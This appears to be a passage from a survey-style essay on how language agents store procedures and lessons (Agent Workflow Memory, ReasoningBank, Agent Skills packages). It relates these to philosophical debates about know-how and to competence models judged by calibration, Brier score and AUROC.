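Agent Workflow Memory also tests whether the variables matter, by comparing AWM with a simpler version that kept whole action sequences and only removed duplicates and invalid steps. On WebArena, the simpler version completed 35.6% of tasks, practically the same as the full method. On a second benchmark, Mind2Web, the abstract workflows did slightly better, with 45.1% of steps correct compared with 43.4%.

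### Workflows on unfamiliar websites

Mind2Web consists of recorded tasks on real websites. At each step the agent predicts the next action, which counts as correct only if it matches the recording. The benchmark separately tests agents on new tasks on familiar websites, on new websites, and on new domains, such as social media instead of shopping. The comparison agent, MindAct, has no stored workflows.

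| Test | MindAct, steps correct | AWM offline, steps correct | AWM online, steps correct | Whole tasks correct, MindAct and AWM online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 36.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% | 2.0% and 4.0% |
| New websites | 30.1% | 33.7% | 33.9% | 2.0% and 1.6% |
| New domains | 18.6% | 32.6% | 35.5% | 1.0% and 1.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that AWM generalises well and that its advantage grows as the test tasks become less like the training tasks. The table supports this conclusion less than it seems to, for three reasons.

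The online version learns from the test tasks themselves. On a new website, it starts writing workflows for that site, so its score measures how fast it learns there rather than whether old workflows carry over.

The offline version is the better test of transfer, but its gain may not come entirely from the workflows. For new domains, the researchers gave it workflows picked at random from all the training domains. These raised the score by 14 points, nearly as much as workflows from the right website did. Routines such as searching and filtering may be similar everywhere. But MindAct also uses a different prompt, which presents each step as a multiple-choice question, and that could account for part of the difference.

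The agents got very few tasks right from start to finish. On new websites, AWM got more individual steps right than MindAct but fewer whole tasks.

A later test with stronger models adds to the doubt. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared an agent using AWM with the same agent without memory. On Mind2Web's new domains, AWM lowered the share of correct steps from 31.9% to 30.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 35.0% to 34.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers were proposing a rival method, so they may have put less work into optimizing AWM. General workflows may also contain little that newer models have not already learned.

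Workflows written as text have one practical advantage over fixed programs. When a user enters "New York" on a flight-booking site, the site often opens a list of nearby airports. Wang and colleagues found that a workflow turned into a callable function failed here because it carried out its remaining actions without responding to the list. An agent that reads the workflow as text can notice the list and choose an airport.

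### Strategies from successes and failures

AWM learns only from attempts that its judge considers successful. Ouyang and colleagues' ReasoningBank also learns from attempts labeled as failures. After each task, a language model labels the attempt a success or a failure without access to the correct answer. ReasoningBank then records strategies that worked in successful attempts, as well as pitfalls from failed attempts and ways to avoid them. One attempt can produce several entries.

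Each entry in ReasoningBank has a title, a one-sentence description and a main text with the reasoning. For instance, a failed attempt to find a customer's oldest order might lead to an entry called "Check every page of a list", which explains that the first page often shows only recent orders. Entries are more abstract than workflows because they contain no clicks or page elements. For a new task, an embedding search finds the most relevant past attempts, and their entries go into the agent's instructions. ReasoningBank adds new entries without merging or deleting old ones.

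On WebArena, without the map site, the success rates were as follows.

| Base model | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems, from 54.0% to 57.4%. On Mind2Web's new domains, it raised the share of correct steps by 3 to 5 points, though each model completed fewer than 2% of tasks correctly.

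Ouyang and colleagues also stress ReasoningBank's results on tasks that span several websites, where it beat the strongest alternative by an average of 4.6 points. That group has only 29 tasks, so each task counts for 3.4 points. ReasoningBank solved one more task than the no-memory baseline with each of two models, and two more with the third.

On the shopping site, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 39.0% of tasks without memory, 46.5% with strategies from successes only, and 49.7% with strategies from both successes and failures. Including failures therefore accounted for about 3 of the 11 points gained. But adding failed attempts to AWM lowered its success rate from 44.4% to 42.2%. This makes sense because a workflow is a procedure to follow, and one taken from a failed attempt is likely to be wrong, so a failure is useful only if the format presents it as a warning.

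Success on WebArena rose by another 2 to 3 points when the model ran each task five times and compared the attempts before writing any strategies. Comparing attempts makes it easier to see which decisions mattered, and ExpeL uses a similar idea when it pairs failed attempts with successful ones.

ReasoningBank hasn't always helped, as its losses in the *MIRIX-2.0* tests show. Its entries also have no field for how often a strategy has worked, so one that has failed ten times can look the same as one that has succeeded ten times.

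### Skill packages

*Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a format that the AI company Anthropic introduced in October 2025 for giving written procedures to its Claude models. Each skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary text. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

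The format spread quickly. Anthropic released it as an open standard in December 2025. Within days, Willison (2025) reported that the format's website listed the coding tools Cursor and VS Code, and then OpenAI's Codex, as supporting it. According to *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic donated the format to a foundation for open AI standards in October 2026.

The main idea is to load a package in stages, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official description of the format, gives approximate sizes for each stage:

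1. When the agent starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context. This takes about 100 tokens per skill.
2. If the model decides that a skill fits the task, it opens the SKILL.md file and reads the instructions, which should take up less than 5,000 tokens.
3. The model reads other files, or runs scripts, only when it needs them.

With 200 installed skills, the first stage takes about 20,000 tokens. Loading the full instructions for all 200 at the maximum recommended size would take a million tokens.

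Anthropic's example is a skill for working with PDF files. When a user asks Claude to fill in a form, Claude has only the skill's name and description in its context, so it runs a command to read SKILL.md. That file refers to forms.md, which has instructions for filling in forms, and Claude reads that too. The package also includes a Python script that lists all the fields in a PDF. Claude can run it without loading the script or the PDF into its context.

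Here the model selects skills by reading their descriptions, whereas in the systems described so far, either the harness put all the stored text into the context or an embedding search selected some of it. The description therefore serves as an option's initiation set, but it is written in ordinary language and may be inaccurate. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,000 public SKILL.md files, calls the description the main mechanism for deciding which skill to activate. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as a poor example. A better description lists what the skill does, such as extracting tables or merging files, and says to use it when a user mentions PDFs, forms or document extraction.

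*Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) compared loading skills on demand with loading every skill in full. Loading on demand used fewer tokens, made the agent more reliable and helped it find the right skills. It was also slower, because the model has to be called again each time the agent opens a file.

A package can hold lessons as well as procedures. Kang (2026), in *Memory-Skill Isomorphism*, stored an agent's lessons in a separate package, with the most important ones in the description and the details in reference files. On one task, the agent failed in all six earlier runs without the lesson and in at most one of eight with it. Kang chose that task because the agent had failed it before, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks. In a follow-up on the same task, the description alone worked as well as the full package.

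### Packages written by people and packages distilled from attempts

Reflections, lessons and workflows usually come from an agent's own attempts, but instruction packages usually don't. Chalef and colleagues state that a person writes each skill in most deployments, and Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* mentions product managers, analysts and domain experts among the people who write them.

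People can write down things an agent is unlikely to discover by trial and error, such as a company's refund policy or a safety rule for a rare emergency. In their survey of agent skills, Zhou and colleagues consider precision the main strength of human-written skills. The main weakness is that experts are slow to write and update them. In SkillsBench, a benchmark cited in *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026), human-curated packages improved performance but model-written ones did not.

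Like any installed skill, a package written by a person is no evidence that an agent has ever used it. The standard's validation tool checks only that the file's header is valid and follows the naming rules. The format requires only a name and a description, though developers can add other information, such as a success rate.

A package distilled from attempts starts with at least some evidence. Chalef and colleagues, who work for the software company Zep, describe a commercial service that produces such packages by first recording each attempt and who or what confirmed the outcome. The service treats an agent's own report of success as weak evidence and a report from a registered test system as strong evidence. It counts a failed attempt and its successful retry as one piece of evidence. A language model then drafts a skill from the confirmed attempts, and a second model checks the draft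 against the recorded events.

One of these packages, from ALFWorld, covers cooling an item and putting it somewhere. It has eight steps, most with an expected result, such as the cooling appliance being closed when the agent reaches it. It also has conditions for when to use the skill and when to stop.

Zep's database links each part of a skill to the events that support it, but the version that agents normally receive omits these links. A human reviewer can therefore look up the evidence for a step, while the agent carrying it out sees only the instructions and has no record of past results from which to judge how likely it is to succeed.

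The evidence behind a skill may also be about a different agent from the one that uses it. Chalef and colleagues had a strong model solve tasks, compiled its attempts into skills and gave these to three weaker models to use on the same tasks. The weaker models' success rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points, mostly on tasks that the strong model had solved. This is a good way to save money on repeated work, though the main experiments didn't test new tasks. Huang and colleagues describe shareable skills as a change from an agent's private memory to portable infrastructure.

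Anthropic suggests mixing the two approaches. It advises authors to ask Claude to record its successful methods and common mistakes as they work together, and hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

The table compares the forms of stored text by what survives from the original attempts.

| Form | What it keeps | What it discards | Does it record failure? |
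|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection (Reflexion) | An explanation of a failed attempt and a plan for the next | All but the last few reflections; no use on other tasks | Yes, every entry follows a failure |
| Stored example (ExpeL) | The full trajectory of a success | Failed attempts, which the agent never retrieves | No |
| Rule (ExpeL) | General advice and an importance count | The task, the steps and the outcomes behind the rule | Only as advice on what to avoid |
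| Workflow (AWM) | The steps, with variables | Particular values and attempts judged to have failed | No |
| Strategy (ReasoningBank) | The reasoning behind a success or a failure | Individual actions and success rates | Yes, as warnings |
| Package written by a person | Instructions, conditions for use, scripts and documents | Does not start from the agent's attempts | Only if the author lists known problems |
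| Package distilled from attempts (Zep) | Steps, expected results and conditions for use, with evidence in the database | Details of individual cases, and the evidence links in the agent's copy | Yes, if the attempts revealed a way to fail |

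## Whether a stored procedure is know-how

A stored workflow describes how to do something, and an agent that follows it often succeeds. Whether the file therefore contains the agent's know-how is an open question. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether written rules could ever amount to know-how, and their arguments apply surprisingly well to language agents.

The dispute is about how know-how, such as knowing how to swim or make a pie, relates to knowledge of facts, such as knowing that Turin is in Italy, which is often called knowledge-that. Philosophers called intellectualists believe that know-how is a special kind of factual knowledge. If they are right, a store of true statements might contain it, but if know-how is something else, adding more statements would never be enough.

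### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the idea that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers a rule or fact that guides it. He imagined a good chess player who teaches a poor one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The poor player can then recite them all on demand but may still play badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or he may think of it but not see that it fits the position or how to apply it.

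An intellectualist could give the player another rule, about when to apply the first one. Ryle's answer, which he repeated in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), is that this never ends:

1. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a rule.
2. Considering a rule is also something that people do well or badly.
3. To do that intelligently, the person must first consider a further rule, and so on without end.

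If the supposition in step 1 were true, nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. People do, so it must be false. At some point a person applies a rule without consulting another rule, and Ryle concluded that know-how comes before factual knowledge and can't be built from it.

The main objection is that an intellectualist doesn't have to accept step 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* entry explains, Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people use facts without considering them. Someone leaving a room knows that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, and does both automatically. A revised regress argument starts from the premise that using a fact requires know-how, whether or not the person considers the fact. Jason Stanley replied that using know-how should then require further know-how, so Ryle would face the same regress.

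Ginet's objection works for people, but it does not help much with an agent that has a store of text. When the weights are frozen, a written rule has no effect until the harness puts it into the context, so the agent has to consult the rule before acting on it. A designer can add entries about when to use other entries, but the model has to apply those too. The regress stops at the base model, which computes the next action from its context without reading a further rule. Both of the poor chess player's problems also occur in agents. The search may not return the right lesson, and the model may misapply a lesson that the search returns.

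### Stanley and Williamson's reply

In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism with an argument from grammar. Someone who knows where the piano is knows the answer to a question, and that answer is a fact. "Mary knows how to make pasta" seems to have the same structure, so Mary should know an answer to the question "How could I make pasta?" One recipe is enough. This gives a definition:

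S knows how to Φ if and only if, for some way w of Φ-ing, S knows that w is a way for S to Φ.

Critics have questioned the grammar, partly because other languages work differently. Russian, for example, has a verb for know-how that never takes a question as its object.

The definition also has an obvious counterexample. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." The beginner correctly believes this but would still sink. Stanley and Williamson answered that the beginner knows the right fact under the wrong mode of presentation, which is roughly a way of thinking about something. In an example by John Perry, a shopper sees a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor and knows that somebody's bag is leaking, but doesn't realise that it is his own. He will behave differently once he thinks of that person as himself. Stanley and Williamson argued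 that, in the same way, a person who can swim thinks of a way of swimming under a practical mode of presentation.

Glick argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this doesn't solve the problem. It is natural to say that the shopper would understand the situation if only he thought of the person with the leaking bag as himself, but not that a man who can't wiggle his ears only needs to think about ear-wiggling differently. Glick also raises the possibility that a pianist has a special, practical way of thinking about her finger movements because she knows how to play. If so, the thought can't be what her know-how consists of.

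In *Practical Senses* (2015), Carlotta Pavese tries to make practical modes of presentation less mysterious by modelling them on the meanings that computer scientists assign to programs. *Practical Representation* illustrates the idea with electronic keyboards. One keyboard has a key for each note and needs four key presses to play a four-note tune. Others have an extra button that plays two, three or all four of the notes. All the keyboards play the same tune, but each breaks the task into commands that it can carry out. Representing a task practically means representing it in terms of commands that the system can execute. In people, practice can turn a sequence of movements into a single command, which psychologists call chunking.

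Skill libraries work similarly. Once Voyager has stored craftWoodenPickaxe, its function for mining cobblestone can call that skill as a single command. Whether an entry is a practical representation in Pavese's sense therefore depends on whether the agent has the functions the entry calls, because without them the agent has only text it can't execute.

The comparison has limits, some of which Pavese points out. It is doubtful that a keyboard's keys represent anything, because we can explain how the keyboard works without assuming that they do. The keys also stay fixed, while the brain issues commands to the muscles as a movement unfolds. Stored functions are more like the keys because they are fixed too, which is why the flight-booking function in Agent Workflow Memory failed.

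### Know-how and ability

Early intellectualists also argued that a person can know how to do something without being able to do it. A ski instructor may know how to do a difficult jump, and teach it well, but be unable to do it herself. A pianist who loses her arms still seems to know how to play the piano even though she can't play any more.

Their opponents distinguish the two cases, holding that the pianist still has a general ability to play and lacks only the circumstances for using it, while the instructor knows how one does the jump but not how to do it herself. Stored skills have a similar ambiguity. A package from a public platform describes how one can do a task, but the agent that installs it may or may not be able to do that task.

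The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the distinction between general and specific abilities to Tony Honoré and Alfred Mele. In Mele's example, he is able to golf, although he hasn't played for years, but he can't golf just now because he is in his office, where there is no room. He has the general ability but lacks the specific one. Likewise, an agent with a working function for mining deepslate can't use it while its character has no iron pickaxe. A single successful run before a skill is added to the library shows that the agent had the specific ability on that occasion, but the skill's name in the library usually suggests a general ability.

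Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that ability isn't sufficient for know-how. In an example by Katherine Hawley, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates the way she taps her cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. Susie reliably annoys Joe, but she doesn't know how to annoy him, because she is wrong about what works. An agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it records that a web form will submit after a five-second wait, when the form actually submits because the agent first closes a hidden pop-up by clicking on an empty part of the page. As long as the agent both clicks and waits, it will succeed, and the lesson will look correct.

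It is less clear whether know-how can depend on luck. Yuri Cath describes a man called Charlie who learns to change a light bulb from a manual. The instructions for light bulbs happen to be correct, but nearly everything else in the book is misleading. Cath thinks that Charlie knows how to change a bulb, even though he was lucky to read the right page. Other philosophers are less sure. If Cath is right, an agent could also gain know-how by installing one good skill from an unreliable collection.

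### Procedural and declarative memory

Psychologists make a related distinction between declarative memory, which holds facts and events that people can usually state, and procedural memory, which shows in what they do. Some of the evidence comes from people with amnesia. A patient known as H.M. could no longer form new memories of facts or events after surgeons removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain to treat epilepsy. But over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words about as well as other people did, and described the result in Ryle's terms.

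These cases are evidence for two memory systems, but they don't settle the philosophical dispute. H.M. couldn't start a trial of the tracing task until someone explained the task to him again. Pavese has argued, as have Stanley and John Krakauer, that his performance therefore depended on knowing facts as well as on trained movements.

ACT-R, the psychologist John Anderson's computer model of human thought, includes an account of how facts turn into skills. It keeps facts in declarative memory and if-then rules in procedural memory. A learner driver might start with the fact that the clutch goes down before a gear change. At each gear change, the model retrieves this fact and uses a general rule for following instructions to act on it. With practice, it compiles these steps into a new rule for pressing the clutch whenever a gear change is due, and no longer has to retrieve the fact.

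Researchers who build language agents often use the term "procedural memory" too. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) state in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* that skills serve as an agent's procedural memory, and Fang and colleagues cite Cohen and Squire when they introduce the term. But Fang and colleagues' system, Memp, adds each retrieved procedure to the agent's context as text. The model can read the text, quote it and answer questions about it, which H.M. could not do with what he had learned about tracing. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, define explicit procedural memory as knowledge that is accessible and modifiable, and value it because people can inspect it. In psychology, declarative memory is typically the kind that is easy to access and state.

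The difference is partly a matter of definition. These researchers classify a memory by its content, so anything about how to do a task counts as procedural. Psychologists also consider how a person holds and uses the memory. By their standard, a written workflow is a declarative memory about a procedure. A stored function is harder to classify because the model can read it as text, but the harness can also run it without the model working through each step.

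The label matters because it suggests that practice will make a skill more fluent, as it does in people. A model with frozen weights processes a workflow the same way on the hundredth reading as on the first. Leung and colleagues note that language models have no clear counterpart to the replay by which the brain is thought to turn single episodes into general knowledge. Retraining the weights on past attempts would be closer to what ACT-R describes. Rewriting a workflow as a function resembles compilation in one way, since it saves the model from reasoning through every step.

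Researchers also disagree about what the weights contain. Badhe and colleagues describe them as semantic memory, meaning knowledge of facts. Leung and colleagues believe the weights also contain procedural knowledge, in an implicit form that is hard to inspect or change. This knowledge is often incomplete. For example, a model may know what a diamond is and still try to smelt one in Minecraft when it should mine diamond ore.

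### A function, a lesson and a recipe book

Ryle distinguishes drill from training. Drill can teach a circus seal a complicated trick without any understanding, while training teaches a person to judge their own performance and correct mistakes. An agent running a function is closer to the drilled seal, because the software carries out each command whether or not it makes sense in the situation. The base model exercises judgement when it decides whether to call the function and when it notices that the function has failed, as the model often did with Agent Skill Induction's outdated sorting function on Target's website.

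A written lesson leaves more for the model to do. Hertzberg (2023) points out in *Acting Automatically* that a person following an instruction manual needs to know what a screw and a screwdriver are and how to use them. Similarly, ExpeL's rule about looking for an item where people normally use it is useless for finding a pan if the model doesn't know where people use pans.

If applying a lesson depends on the model, the same stored experience should have different effects with different models. Fang and colleagues gave three models correct past trajectories from the same training set. They tested the models on ALFWorld's household tasks and on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips that must meet requirements such as a budget.

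| Base model | ALFWorld test tasks, without and with trajectories | TravelPlanner hard constraints, without and with trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.1 and 74.3 | 12.9 and 8.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0 and 71.8 | 33.1 and 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3 and 69.6 | 7.3 and 12.7 |

On ALFWorld, all three models improved by at least 28 points, so the stored text helped a great deal. On TravelPlanner's hard constraints, the trajectories helped Qwen but made the other two worse. These are old models, but the result illustrates why nobody can tell from an entry alone what an agent will do with it.

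Fang and colleagues also found that procedures built with a stronger model can help a weaker one. This is a little surprising, because telling somebody how to swim doesn't usually enable them to swim. Probably the weaker model could already carry out the individual actions, such as opening a drawer, and lacked only a good order for them. Similarly, a person who can already chop, fry and boil can learn a new dish from a recipe.

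A skill package whose steps all call a tool that no harness provides is like a recipe book that nobody can cook from because every recipe needs an oven that no longer exists. Ryle wrote that recipes describe how good chefs cook, but that a chef's excellence lies in the cooking. He also contrasted "museum-possession" of knowledge with "workshop-possession". Someone with only museum-possession might be able to recite the distance from Oxford to Henley, but not use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village along the way. The unusable recipe book doesn't give anyone even museum-possession unless they have learned its contents.

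Intellectualists would reach the same conclusion, because even if every statement in the book is true, nobody knows those statements in the practical way that know-how requires. This is a strong argument against locating know-how in an entry alone, since the text of a recipe could stay the same after everyone who could follow it had died.

### Otto's notebook

The remaining possibility is that the model and the store have the know-how together. Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a similar idea about human memory in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes new information in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before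 he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

Otto's notebook qualifies because he uses it constantly, can easily get information from it and trusts what he reads. Clark and Chalmers also suggested, more tentatively, that the information must be there because he accepted it in the past. A library that an agent builds for itself could meet these conditions fairly well, although the search sometimes misses an entry. Skills an agent has installed but never used wouldn't meet the last condition.

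The main objection, from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa's *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), is that an object doesn't become part of a person's mind just because the person interacts with it closely. A pencil may be essential for a long calculation without being part of the person doing it. By the same reasoning, a skill library could be indispensable to an agent and still be only a tool it uses.

This objection is weaker for language agents in one respect. Otto is still a person with beliefs and skills without his notebook, but a base model can't act on an environment at all without a harness, so some external software has to count as part of the agent. But thousands of agents can share one library, which makes it look more like a golf course than a golfer's memory. An agent that loses access to the library loses a general ability if the library is part of the agent, but only a specific ability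 if the library is like a golf course.

Otto's notebook contains a fact, an address, but not his ability to read or to find his way around. So even if Clark and Chalmers are right, they have shown only that factual knowledge can extend into an external store, and extending this conclusion to know-how requires a further argument.

### Where the know-how lies

The positions locate the know-how in different places.

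| Position | Function that the agent runs | Lesson that the model interprets | Recipe book nobody can cook from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryle | In the base model's judgement about when to use the function and whether it worked | In the base model, which applies the lesson | Nowhere |
| Intellectualism, with Pavese's account of practical representation | In an agent that can execute the function and knows what it achieves | In an agent that knows the method and can carry out its steps | Nowhere |
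| Procedural memory defined by content | In the entry | In the entry | In the entry |
| Extended memory, applied to know-how | In the model and the store together | In the model and the store together | Nowhere |

Defining procedural memory by its content is useful for organising a database, but as an account of know-how it wrongly implies that the recipe book knows how to cook. The other three positions require something that can carry out the procedure. They disagree mainly about how much the stored entry contributes to know-how.

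Removing a stored procedure is one way to test whether it holds the know-how for a task. Voyager did almost as well on its new-world tasks without its library, so most of the know-how for those tasks was already in the rest of the agent. AutoGPT succeeded at them only when it had Voyager's library, and then only sometimes. When it did succeed, it is reasonable to say that AutoGPT and the library had the know-how together, because the library's programs could do nothing until an agent called them.

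The most plausible view is therefore that know-how usually belongs to the combination of model, harness and entry, and that how much each contributes depends on the task. On this view, an agent can gain or lose know-how when a developer replaces its base model, even if every entry in its library stays the same.

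## What a model of one's own competence must contain

If know-how belongs to the base model, the harness and the stored entry together, an agent needs information about all three to predict its own success. It also needs information about its surroundings, because a workflow for booking flights may stop working when the airline redesigns its website.

A competence model is a representation that gives, for any task q, an estimate of

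P(success | q, this agent, present conditions).

"This agent" covers the base model, the harness and the store. The present conditions include the character's inventory, the state of the website and the number of steps left. Success needs a fixed definition too. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) defines competence at a goal as the probability that the agent reaches it from a given starting state within a set number of steps.

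### An ability, a list, a log and an estimate

Four things are easy to confuse here.

| What the agent has | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An ability | The agent usually books the right flight | Any record that it can |
| A list of abilities | "Can book flights" | How often, and under what conditions |
| A log of outcomes | 14 one-way bookings, 11 of them correct | The chance of success on a kind of trip it has never booked |
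| An estimate | 0.8 for a one-way flight, 0.3 for a trip with four stops | How to book a flight |

An agent can have abilities, a list of them, or predictions about how it will do on a task, each without the others. Voyager solved most of its new-world tasks without its library, so it had abilities that weren't on any list. An installed skill package is listed whether or not the agent can use it. Voyager's prompts also include lists of completed and failed tasks, but those lists contain no predictions about other tasks.

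Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a design that stores an agent's skills separately from its self-model. The self-model's capability estimates come from benchmarks and task outcomes. Software outside the language model writes those estimates, so the agent can't declare itself competent. Yang reports no experiments with the design.

### Monitoring and control

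*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a psychology paper on how people judge their own memory, divides thinking into an object level, which carries out a task, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring updates that model with information from the object level, and control is the meta-level starting, continuing, changing or stopping what the object level does. A student learning vocabulary is monitoring when she judges how well she knows a word, and exercising control when she moves on to the next one.

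A system can have either monitoring or control without the other. Nelson and Narens call a system with only monitoring "spylike" and compare it to a time traveller who isn't allowed to affect history. A system with only control gets no feedback on its commands.

Poor monitoring leads to poor control, even when a system has both. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled only 49% of the items. Their decisions to stop studying may have made sense given their beliefs, but they had learned far less than they thought.

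In this theory of memory, learners choose study methods from a "metacognitive library", which holds an estimated rate of learning for each method with each kind of item. Mental imagery, for example, might have a high rate for concrete nouns and a low one for formulas. Most skill libraries for language agents store the methods without the rates. Voyager monitors a new program only once, when it decides whether to store it.

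### Bandura on past success and self-belief

Bandura's *Self-efficacy* (1977) distinguishes an outcome expectation, which is a person's estimate that a behaviour will lead to a certain result, from an efficacy expectation, which is the conviction that one can carry out that behaviour. Someone may be sure that practising two hours a day would make them a good pianist but doubt that they could keep it up. A stored skill is closer to an outcome expectation, because it describes steps that lead to a result but not whether this agent can carry them out.

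Efficacy expectations vary in magnitude (how difficult a task a person feels capable of), generality (how far the confidence extends beyond the original situation) and strength (how well it survives setbacks). People form them from their own past performance, which Bandura considered especially influential, and also from watching others, from encouragement and from their own bodily reactions. A success should raise confidence less if the task was easy, took great effort or was done with a lot of help. By this reasoning, a program that worked only after three rounds of corrections is weaker evidence of competence than one that worked immediately, but Voyager's library stores both in the same way.

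Bandura tested whether people's expectations predict more than their past performance does. Adults with a severe fear of snakes worked with a therapist until they completed every task in the treatment, including letting a boa constrictor crawl freely in their laps. They then rated their confidence on 18 tasks and attempted them with another boa and a corn snake, which looked very different.

| Basis for predicting full success | Errors with another boa | Errors with the corn snake |
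|---|---|---|
| Full success in treatment | 28% | 52% |
| Maximum confidence after treatment | 21% | 24% |

These people all had the same perfect record, but their expectations differed, and those expectations predicted how they did with the unfamiliar snake much better than the record did. The result doesn't carry over directly to language agents. All the participants were physically able to do the tasks, so confidence could help them succeed by keeping them from giving up, whereas an agent that lacks a necessary tool will fail however confident it is.

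### Five tests for a competence model

A competence model has to cover failures as well as successes, because calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts. A missing entry in a skill library doesn't show that the agent can't do a task, since the agent may never have tried it.

The model must also include how likely the agent is to succeed at a task, because language models choose their actions partly at random and the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Whether a given chance is good enough depends on the stakes. If success earns $1 and failure costs $1, a task is worth attempting at any chance above 0.5. If failure costs $4, the chance must be above 0.8. An agent with a 0.7 chance should accept the first offer and decline the second, but it couldn't work this out from a label such as "can do".

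The model must cover tasks the agent hasn't tried, since those are where the agent most needs a prediction. Its predictions should be better than guesses for tasks that resemble earlier ones, but they don't have to be good for every task.

The estimates should change when the agent changes. Fang and colleagues found that the same stored trajectories can help one base model and harm another. An estimate that stays the same when a developer replaces the base model describes the store rather than the agent that uses it.

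Finally, the estimate should affect what the agent attempts. This is the most debatable test, because a weather forecast is still a model of the weather if nobody acts on it. A developer's private spreadsheet of an agent's success rates could pass the other four tests, but it would be the developer's knowledge. To count as the agent's own knowledge, it has to be available when the agent, including its harness, decides what to do. Passing this test doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that models chose among paid tasks roughly rationally given their own estimates, but that the estimates were too high.

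### Calibration, the Brier score and AUROC

Such estimates can be judged by their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between predicted chances and actual success rates, so a well-calibrated agent solves about 70% of the tasks it rates at 0.7. Discrimination is the agent's ability to rate the tasks it will solve higher than those it will fail. AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen solved task has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half.

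The Brier score reflects both. If pᵢ is the prediction for task i, and yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. In this invented example, an agent solves tasks A and C and fails B and D.

| Predictor | A, solved | B, failed | C, solved | D, failed | Average | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
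| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The mixed predictor's Brier score is (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.1²) / 4 = 0.165. Of the four pairs of a solved and a failed task, only C and B are in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 3/4.

The constant predictor is perfectly calibrated because the agent solves half the tasks, but it is useless for choosing among them. The overconfident predictor has the worst Brier score but a perfect AUROC. Someone who knew its bias could lower all its estimates and get an excellent predictor, but no such correction would help the constant predictor.

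The expected Brier score is also lowest, which is best, when the prediction equals the true chance. If the true chance is 0.2, a prediction of 0.2 has an expected score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a prediction of 0 and 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5. Researchers can therefore use the score to train agents to give honest estimates.

Without such training, most models resemble the overconfident predictor but are much worse at telling which tasks they will solve. Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports overestimates of 13 to 41 percentage points on tasks in a computer terminal. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026)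 found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%.

### What a library of successes loses

Suppose two agents have the same program for exporting a sales report. It worked in 7 of 10 attempts for one agent and in 1 of 10 for the other. If each library keeps a program after one success and doesn't record failures, both libraries hold the same entry, and nobody can tell from them that the success rates differ.

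Two counts would be enough to preserve it. A common method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first attempt. After S successes in n attempts, the updated beliefs form a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. Its mean is

(S + 1) / (n + 2).

This gives 8/12 = 0.67 for the first agent and 2/12 = 0.17 for the second.

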